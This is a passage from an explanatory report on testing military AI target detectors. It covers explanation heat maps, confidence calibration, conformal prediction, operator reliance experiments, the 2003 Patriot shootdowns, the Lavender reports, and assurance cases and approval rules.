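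This matters for radar, where vehicles are usually much brighter than the ground. A heat map might highlight a tank mainly because the tank is bright. Clark and colleagues did not test radar images, Grad-CAM or D-RISE, so their results are only a reason to run the same experiment on a radar detector.

Explanation maps did better in an experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, where a network learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile". The network was right on 98% of marked images and 63% of clean ones. On marked images, the map's hottest point lay on the square 96% of the time with a simple saliency map and 100% of the time with Grad-CAM. For a normal network, the figure was 0% with both methods. The square was probably a much stronger clue than Clark and colleagues' watermark, which would make it easier to find.

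Averaging heat maps over many images may help reveal a model's reliance on weaker clues. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained to tell horses from zebras on images, some of which had a watermark. When 25% of the training images had the watermark, it changed accuracy by only 3.6% but ranked between second and third in importance among 12 parts of the image, so its influence showed up in the heat maps earlier than in accuracy.

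In that experiment, the researchers knew about the watermark and made it one of the 12 parts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can also reveal a cue the tester does not know about. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. Heat maps and concept activation could find the tag and the stripes if the tester knew what to look for, but did worse with the blur. When the cue was unknown, none of the methods reliably revealed it, and a study with 200 people gave similar results. The heat maps also falsely flagged models that did not use the cue. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues.

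Explanations by example can pass a planted-cue test too. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a patch on training images of dogs and then on test images of ships, and traced the resulting errors to particular training images and the pixels in them. As the share of patched dog images rose, the method concentrated more on the patch. Such an explanation may be more useful to a developer than a heat map of the test image because it shows which training data need fixing.

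Shaya cites a radar case in which a heat map exposed a fault. Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. Brightness is unlikely to explain this result, since grass is darker than a vehicle. Other researchers also confirmed the fault in the benchmark experiments by removing parts of the image. Using a heat map to find a possible fault and then an experiment to confirm it is a good approach.

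### What a confidence score should mean

A detector is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

Of 100 reports at 0.80, about 80 should be right. The usual summary of how far a detector falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the reports into $B$ groups by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each, and average the gaps by group size:

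$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Consider an invented test with 500 alerts.

| Confidence | Alerts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is $0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.17$. Most of it comes from the alerts an operator would be most inclined to accept. Chance could easily explain the gap of 0.05, since 100 alerts give a standard error of about 0.05, but not plausibly the gap of 0.20.

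Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still be useless. In this test, 360 of the 500 alerts were correct, so software that gave every alert a confidence of 0.72 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose between two alerts. ECE also ignores missed targets, because a miss produces no alert to score. A supplier should publish the table used to calculate the ECE, along with the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

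Developers can often correct the scores by relabelling them, for instance by showing 0.75 wherever the software used to show 0.95. The correction works only where conditions resemble those of the test. A change in how common targets are is enough to ruin it, even if every image looks the same as before. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the objects are launchers, and it gives an object a score of 0.99. The odds are 99 to 1. If only one object in 1,000 is a launcher in the field, the odds become

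$$99\times\frac{0.001}{0.999}\approx 0.099$$

which is a probability of 9%. Testers therefore need to know roughly how common targets will be before they can say what a score means.

### The Air Force detector that expected 90%

The best-known military example of poor calibration comes from Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine included in its news digest *Ukraine defense* in December 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a recent test of an experimental target recognition program that had performed well in perfect conditions.

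At first, the program had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second set of data. He was more worried about its confidence, saying, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time." He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets.

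If every report carried a confidence score of 0.90, the calibration error would be 0.65. A commander who relied on ten such reports would expect nine real missiles, but there would be only two or three.

Simpson gave only round figures, did not say how many images were used, and did not define "accurate". The 90% could be an average score or the success rate in the earlier conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show which change caused the fall. The angle alone could have been enough. When Shaya trained networks on 40 vehicle types at 15° below the horizontal, accuracy was 88.0% at that angle and 22.4% at 60°. The tasks were different, so the similarity to Simpson's figures is a coincidence, but a fall of that size is clearly possible.

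A heat map might not have helped the operators either. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who lead data science work at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, write in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that explanations for object detectors often get worse when the data change.

### Refusing unfamiliar images

A detector should be able to decline to answer when it cannot recognise something. DAIS distinguishes interpretable systems, which show what they have learned, from uncertainty-aware systems, which indicate gaps in that learning.

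The simplest rule is to reject any report with a low confidence score. It fails in exactly the Air Force situation, because a rule that rejected scores under 0.80 would accept a report with 0.90. Another approach measures how far a new image lies from the training images, using features $f$ from inside the network:

$$d(x)=\min_j\lVert f(x)-f(t_j)\rVert$$

The detector gives no answer when $d(x)$ exceeds a limit. Developers might set the limit so that 95% of familiar test images pass, but that does not determine how many unfamiliar images will pass. The network may have learned to ignore the details that distinguish an unfamiliar vehicle from a familiar one, in which case their features will be close together. Testers have to measure how often the detector rejects vehicles, sensors and places that the developer did not use to choose the limit.

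Rejecting reports can also remove correct ones. In a hypothetical example, a detector makes 900 reports on familiar images, 90% of them correct, and 100 on unfamiliar images, 25% of them correct, so 83.5% are correct overall. A filter then rejects 5% of the familiar reports and 60% of the unfamiliar ones, regardless of whether they are right. Of the 895 reports that remain, 87.1% are correct. But more than half of the 105 rejected reports were also correct, so the system should send them to an analyst rather than discard them.

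Some changes can be detected without examining the image. The angle check that Shaya suggested would have flagged the Air Force program's new data if it had also covered the type of sensor, but it would not catch new camouflage in images from the old sensor.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It does not require the detector's scores to be calibrated.

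Developers take $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training. For each they compute $s_i = 1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the score that the model gave to the correct label. They sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value $q$. For a new object, the software reports every label whose score is at least $1-q$.

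With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th value is 0.80, the software reports every label that scores at least 0.20. An object that scores 0.55 for "tank", 0.30 for "howitzer" and 0.15 for "truck" then gets the set {tank, howitzer}. The guarantee holds because the new object's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ordering, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90.

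That argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new object and the 99 examples were equally likely to arrive in any order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If all 99 examples show missiles at an oblique angle and the new image comes from directly above, its value may well be larger than any of the others. If the right label now scores below 0.20 in 60% of images, the sets will contain it only 40% of the time, while the display still shows 90%. The assumption also fails if an enemy chooses new camouflage or if all 99 examples come from one video pass.

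Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average across all objects. If launchers are rare enough, the sets could contain the right label for 95% of trucks but only 50% of launchers. Developers can set a separate limit for each class, but they then need enough examples of each. The method also applies only to objects that the detector has found. It expresses doubt well within the tested operating conditions but is poorly suited to revealing when the detector is outside them.

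### Who benefits from an explanation?

Wood notes that both the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense list explainability as a factor in developing and using autonomous weapons responsibly. Lindelauf and Meerveld argue that armed forces need to see how a system works to use it safely and in line with their goals. They suggest contracts that would let trusted government partners audit proprietary systems, since companies often keep their methods secret.

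Wood agrees that explanations help designers and people who investigate faults, but doubts that they help in combat. If a weapon works without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation. If someone can intervene, a short explanation may omit the detail that matters, and a full one may take too long to read. He also worries that explanations create unwarranted confidence. Commanders might think that anyone trained on one system can run another, or treat explainability as a formality before deployment.

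Wood thinks it matters more that operators can predict what the system will do. He compares them to the handler of a combat dog, who cannot read the dog's mind but knows its habits better than an animal psychologist would. As an example of failure, he cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. He attributes this to overconfidence and poor teamwork between people and machines, rather than to any difficulty in understanding how the ship's combat system worked.

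The case supports his claim that explanations are not enough, but it is not evidence that they do harm. He argues that they create unwarranted confidence but gives no experiment to support this. Familiarity with a system also has limits. A crew that had used the Air Force program for a year at oblique angles would have learned to trust it, and would probably have been as wrong as the software when the angle changed.

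Wood may also be too optimistic about designers. An engineer who uses an unfaithful heat map to look for faults can miss a real one or spend weeks on a false one, as the planted-cue experiments suggest. The evidence supports some uses much better than others:

| Use | Support | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a suspected false cue | Good | Confirm it by changing the cue and measuring the output |
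| Searching for unknown faults | Mixed | Treat the map as a lead, and never as proof that there are no faults |
| Showing a buyer that the detector "looks at the tank" | Poor | Ask for accuracy with the vehicle hidden |
| Helping an operator accept or reject a report | Unproven by these tests | Run an experiment with operators |
| Investigating a strike | Limited | Keep the image, software version and settings |

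Explanations are probably less useful for assigning responsibility than their supporters hope. After a wrong strike, a faithful heat map might show that the detector reacted to a building behind the vehicle, but not who decided to use a detector trained on oblique images with a sensor pointed straight down. To find that out, an investigator needs the test report, the approved operating envelope and a log of the sensor and angle.

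## Testing whether operators decide better with the detector

In many military systems, a person looks at the detector's report before anyone acts on it, so testers also have to measure how well the person and the detector do together.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two resulting errors. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, such as a report that a bus is a missile launcher. In an error of omission, the operator overlooks a launcher because the detector gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the advice is better. Appropriate reliance means accepting the detector's output when it is right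 and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Consider an invented detector that labels every aircraft either "hostile" or "friendly" and is right with probability $p$. Operators accept a share $a$ of its right answers and reject a share $r$ of its wrong ones. With only two labels, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one, so the accuracy of the team is

$$A = pa + (1-p)r$$

The table shows the result if operators accept 95% of the right answers.

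| Detector's accuracy | Operators reject 30% of wrong answers | Operators reject 80% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 93.5% |
| 50%, because an enemy is deceiving it | 62.5% | 87.5% |

At 90%, the less critical operators make the team slightly worse than the detector alone. To improve on the detector, operators need

$$r > \frac{p(1-a)}{1-p}$$

which is 45% here. For a detector that is right 99% of the time, the formula gives 495%, so operators who wrongly reject 5% of its right answers would lower the accuracy even if they caught every error. That isn't necessarily a reason to remove them, because some errors matter more than others and an enemy might push the detector's accuracy down to 50%.

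Comparing both teams with operators who have no detector also matters. If the teams would be right 80% of the time on their own, the detector helps both in normal conditions. But when an enemy deceives it, the less critical team does 17.5 percentage points worse than it would without the detector.

A questionnaire on trust cannot measure any of this because it records only an attitude, and the same attitude may be sensible when the detector is right 90% of the time and dangerous when it is right 50% of the time. Counting how often operators accept reports also reveals little. In normal conditions, the two teams in the table accept 92.5% and 87.5% of all reports, although the first catches 30% of the errors and the second catches 80%. Testers have to know the right answer to each report and calculate $a$ and $r$ separately.

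### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. Each cadet did ten trials with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. After most answers, the cadet saw advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

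In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time. These rates include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice trials right compared with 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the adjustment also covered practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training helped, but they acknowledge that the study cannot prove it.

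They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The trial counts make this doubtful. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 easier trials should have had it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes selecting those in which it disagreed. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the true rate of aversion would be much lower.

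The study's trust questionnaire predicted behaviour poorly. Cadets and the public reported similar trust, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. Individual trust scores also did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets acted as gunners protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and was allowed to shoot anyone who showed clear hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated a detector's output, and the labels were either correct or incorrect. Neither kind of label made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

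The cadets had plenty of room to improve. If the published coefficients come from a standard logistic model, then in the sharper version of one scene, cadets made the right decision about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera. That would mean they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels did not measurably improve their decisions.

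One likely reason is that Dobos and colleagues told the cadets that the labels could be wrong. The cadets could also see the person directly, which an operator watching a radar screen usually cannot do. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In another scene, the estimate for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, so correct labels could have helped substantially or done slight harm.

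*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested a close replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, republished in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who conducted the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

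This is good evidence that the participants were more cautious about AI than about human analysts, but weaker evidence that they were too cautious, because a lower approval rate is an improvement if it comes from rejecting bad targets. Telling the difference would require knowing which strikes were right and comparing $a$ and $r$. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* also describes the study as a survey experiment, so the participants were not tired, under fire or responsible for a real death.

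The system in the Israeli study recommended targets based on intelligence, which is a different task from finding tanks in an image. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. Reassuring results may not apply either.

Other experiments have found clear over-reliance. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. When a usually reliable aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

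These results may be compatible. The students had a long, routine monitoring task, in which a good aid gives people a reason to stop looking. The Israeli participants made individual decisions about killing people, and would probably have considered each one carefully. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it suggests that a short trial with dramatic decisions could miss the over-reliance that develops during a quiet eight-hour watch.

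### Do explanations and confidence displays help?

The Israeli study also tested explanations. According to Shereshevsky, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap in approval between AI and human sources. "Explainable AI" features also led to more thoughtful evaluations, according to the abstract. This is encouraging, but closing the gap doesn't necessarily improve decisions, because an explanation can also make people accept wrong recommendations.

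Suppose an explanation leads operators to accept 95% of the detector's right answers, up from 85%, but to reject only 30% of its wrong answers, down from 60%.

| Detector's accuracy | Team without the explanation | Team with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The explanation helps operators make better decisions in normal conditions but leads them to worse ones when the detector is deceived. Evaluators who tested only normal conditions (the first row) would therefore recommend it.

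Kahn and colleagues tested a simple confidence message by describing some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases after advice from the supposedly well-tested advisers and in 4.6% after advice from the others. The public responded about equally to both kinds of adviser.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description that came with it. The cadets were therefore responding to a claim that did not predict accuracy. A supplier's brochure might have the same effect, as might a 90% confidence score from a detector that is right 25% of the time, like the one the US Air Force tested.

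According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, displays best counter automation bias when they make users think about the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Giving a detector's operator quick access to a second sensor may therefore be more useful than adding a heat map, which may not accurately show how the detector reached its result. Testers should try any such display with both correct and incorrect detector reports.

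### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operators can catch a detector's errors only if they have other information and time to use it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three people aboard.

On 23 March, the Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the crew checked for a signal from the aircraft's identification transponder, received none and fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. The board judged the software's criteria for recognising such missiles too broad for the threat in Iraq. It also found that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false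 alarms. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked its full communications equipment, which left the crew little chance of learning from others that the aircraft was friendly.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18. US Central Command investigated and found that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board called for more operator involvement and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000 (an invented rate), it would report about four false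 missiles alongside the nine real ones.

The army had taught its operators to trust the software, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little evidence that it was wrong, so automation bias in the crews does not fully explain these deaths. Telling operators to be more sceptical would probably have achieved little without better communications and more time, and could have led to more deaths if the next missile had been real.

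Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example of the opposite error. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. The official American investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending. In both accounts, the crew would have done better to rely on the system's data, so training that taught only distrust of automation would not have helped.

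### Reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published accounts from unnamed Israeli sources about Lavender, a system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* repeats the main claims. One source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The army reportedly knew at the time that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

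The Israeli military disputes this account. It said +972 had exaggerated the role and impact of its AI tools, according to Responsible Statecraft. According to an article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE*, the military's basic principle is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. The NZ Herald reported that the military also says its assessments of collateral damage comply with the law of armed conflict.

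Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The public evidence cannot settle the question because it comes largely from unnamed sources and official statements.

Even if the 20-second figure is right, it does not prove automation bias. The West Point cadets had at most 10 seconds, which can be enough when the answer is visible in the picture. What the reviewers reportedly checked is more worrying than how long they took. Checking that a person is male can catch only the errors in which the system marked a woman, so every civilian man it wrongly marked would get through, however long the reviewer looked.

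The sources also said that the army did not require officers to examine the intelligence behind each recommendation. If so, the problem was mainly the army's policy, and it could have occurred even if officers had the aversion to AI seen in the Israeli experiments. People who are cautious about AI in a survey may still approve its recommendations quickly when their commanders expect them to. A trial should therefore use the same orders, quotas and time limits that crews will have in war.

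### Designing a trial with operators

An adequate trial compares at least two groups of crews on the same scenes, one using the detector and one using its existing equipment. Testers should assign the crews at random, score the detector alone on the same scenes, and add a third group if they want to test an explanation or a confidence display. The crews should come from the units that will use the system, and some should be average crews.

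Without such a comparison, it is hard to attribute an improvement to the software. Kahn and colleagues repeat a claim that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. The gain may well be real, but sensors, communications and procedures also changed between the two periods.

The test has to give operators a realistic workload. Shereshevsky illustrates how much the pace could change by contrasting a human-led process that identifies 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. An operator who examines two reports carefully in a quiet room may handle the fiftieth report of the day very differently.

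Testers also have to plant errors, because a good detector makes too few for them to measure $r$. They can do this safely with recorded scenes in a simulator. Suppose 20 crews each stand an eight-hour watch with ten reports an hour, and two of each crew's 80 reports are wrong, for a total of 40 errors. If the correlation between a crew's responses to its two errors is 0.3, the 40 errors provide about as much information as 31 independent ones. A measured rejection rate of 80% would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

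Planting more errors would give a more precise figure but could distort it. If a quarter of the reports are wrong, crews will soon become suspicious and catch errors they would miss in normal use. Adding crews or watches is a better way to gain precision. Testers should also include targets the detector does not report and compare how many each group misses. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before they saw any advice.

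Having operators decide before they see the detector's advice shows whether the advice changed their minds. In the field, however, operators usually see the detector's box as soon as they see the image. The main trial should therefore present the display as operators will use it, and measure the detector's effect by comparing their decisions with those of a group without a detector.

Testers should run some watches with the detector outside its operating envelope, for example with a new sensor angle or a new kind of decoy. The detector's errors should be clustered, as they would be after a real change in conditions. At ten reports an hour, a crew that rejects 30% of wrong reports accepts 0.7 wrong reports an hour when the detector is 90% accurate and 3.5 when it is 50% accurate. Testers should record how long the crew takes to notice the change and what it does next.

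Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 lists eight areas of human-machine integration that operational testers must evaluate, and requires a strategy for evaluating human-machine teams. The table matches each area with something a trial could record. The right-hand column contains suggestions, not official requirements.

| Area in the manual | What to record in the trial |
|---|---|
| Tasks of the system and the human | Who makes each decision, and what would count as an error |
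| Usability | Time needed to find the evidence behind a report |
| Accuracy, response time and workload | $a$, $r$, unreported targets found, seconds per decision and size of the backlog |
| Ability to predict and interpret the system across the operating envelope, and when it leaves it | Crew's forecast of whether the detector will be right in each new scene |
| Confidence between user and system | Difference in acceptance between right and wrong reports |
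| Ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Minutes until the crew notices a failure, and errors accepted by then |
| Instructions and resources | Results of crews who had only the standard training and documents |
| Effectiveness and suitability of the team | Right decisions per hour, compared with crews who have no detector |

Two of these areas need stricter definitions than the manual gives. It describes workload as how much work the system can handle, so a programme office could measure the software's capacity and ignore operator exhaustion, but elsewhere it calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. The manual also calls for testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". A crew that accepted every report would show high confidence, so the table instead uses the difference in crews' acceptance of right and wrong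 reports.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons also asks states to detect and correct it. Kahn and colleagues point out that such efforts pay less attention to aversion. If a trial measured only how many errors operators caught, a crew that rejected every report would get a perfect score.

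## Deciding whether to field the detector, and keeping the evidence current

After testing, someone has to decide whether the results justify a particular use of the detector. An assurance case records the reasoning for that decision. It contains a claim, an argument for it, the evidence behind each step and the known gaps. British defence has long used this format for safety, calling it a "safety case".

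Test results alone don't support a claim about how a detector will perform in war. If a detector finds 93 of 100 vehicles on a test range, the developer still has to argue that the range resembles the battlefield and that the troops will get the same software. Writing these assumptions down lets a reviewer challenge them.

### A case for an invented detector

Suppose version 3.1 of a detector searches daytime drone video for tracked armoured vehicles. The claim is that, over farmland and forest, it is good enough to direct an analyst's attention to these vehicles. All figures in this example are invented.

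| Step in the argument | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| It finds at least 80% of uncovered vehicles on each kind of ground | 93 of 100 independent passes over farmland, 88 of 100 over forest | No snow |
| It raises at most one false alarm an hour | 11 false alarms in 24 hours of recordings | All recordings come from one district |
| It finds more than half of camouflaged vehicles | 61 of 100 passes, in the worst appearance the testers could create | Only two types of net |
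| Analysts catch most of its wrong reports | A trial with 20 crews, who rejected 80% of them | No watch longer than eight hours |
| The drone runs the software that passed | Matching file fingerprints, and tests on the drone's own processor | None known |

Every gap in the evidence should have a restriction, another test or a named person who accepts the risk. Here the commander might ban use over snow until the testers have flown there, and accept the risk from unfamiliar nets.

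An assurance case can also merely confirm what everyone already believes. After a fire destroyed an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Paying someone outside the programme to look for flaws in the argument is a good protection against this.

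### How the demands change with the use

The case above supports only one use. If the army wants the same software to recommend targets or guide a weapon, it needs a new claim and more evidence.

| Use | Most serious error | Who can catch it | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing an analyst's attention | A missed vehicle, if analysts stop searching elsewhere | The analyst, who sees the whole video | Detection rate, and false alarms per hour that the analyst can handle |
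| Recommending a target | A civilian vehicle or decoy reported as a tank | The operator, with enough time and a second source | Results for look-alikes and decoys, and an operator trial under wartime orders |
| Guiding a weapon after its link is lost | An attack on the wrong vehicle | Nobody | A limit on wrong attacks per flight, and proof that the weapon stops when it should |

The last use can require far more testing than the others. Suppose a weapon loses its link and searches an area with $m$ civilian vehicles, and the developer claims at most a 1% chance that it will mistake any of them for a tank. If $f$ is the chance of a mistake on each vehicle and mistakes are independent, the claim requires $(1-f)^m \ge 0.99$. To support it with 95% confidence, the testers need a run of $n$ civilian vehicles without a mistake, where

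$$n \ge m\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298\,m$$

If there are 50 civilian vehicles in the search area, the weapon would have to examine 14,904 civilian vehicles in tests without a mistake, compared with 597 if there are two. The tests would have to use mostly different vehicles in different places. Reducing the search area may therefore be an easier way to make the claim credible than running a larger test.

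American policy makes a similar distinction. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023, covers semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If the platform loses communications, the weapon must not select and engage a target that an operator had not already selected. It may continue towards a tank the operator chose, but a weapon that looks for another tank counts as autonomous.

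In practice, the detector can blur this distinction by switching targets. If the chosen tank drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side, the detector may follow the tractor, and the weapon then attacks something no operator selected. Testers should count such switches separately, because an average detection rate would hide them.

### Who approves it

In the United States, the armed services run the operational tests of weapons. For programmes on its oversight list, the test oversight office, DOT&E, approves the test plans, reports on the results and approves exceptions to Manual 5000.101. By law, a major weapon programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational testing and DOT&E has reported. DOT&E does not decide whether to field the weapon, and the official in charge of the programme can then go ahead despite a critical report.

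Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review under Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense describes as additional to the extensive testing and reviews that any weapon requires. Under the 2023 text, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised defences against fast attacks. A detector that only directs an analyst's attention would normally not need this review.

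Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the review is. After the 2023 revision of the directive, Breaking Defense cited an official statement that no weapon had yet needed the review, though later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

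The 2023 rules may also have changed. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Anyone relying on the 2023 rules should therefore check for a newer version. According to Senator Gallego's office, one aim of the update is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. Annual review could be useful for technology that changes this quickly, provided the Pentagon states with each revision which older test results still count.

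The British directive, JSP 936, leaves more of the decision to the organisation that runs the project. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. JSP 936 also requires more confidence when the risk of failure is higher, so a British team that moves a detector from directing attention to guiding a weapon should expect to need stronger evidence and more senior approval.

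Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. US policy also requires legal reviews of weapons, although the United States is not a party. Lawyers reviewing a weapon that relies on a detector need to know how often the detector mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, and where. Commanders must still judge each attack on its own facts, because approval of the weapon doesn't make every attack with it lawful.

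All these approvals depend on what people will do with the detector's output, which can change even if the software doesn't. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine presents this as a future arrangement, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the Pentagon does adopt the arrangement, the fourth step in the invented case would fail, because analysts who only monitor may not examine each report.

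### Cuts to the American test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of DOT&E. The table shows authorised civilian positions from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
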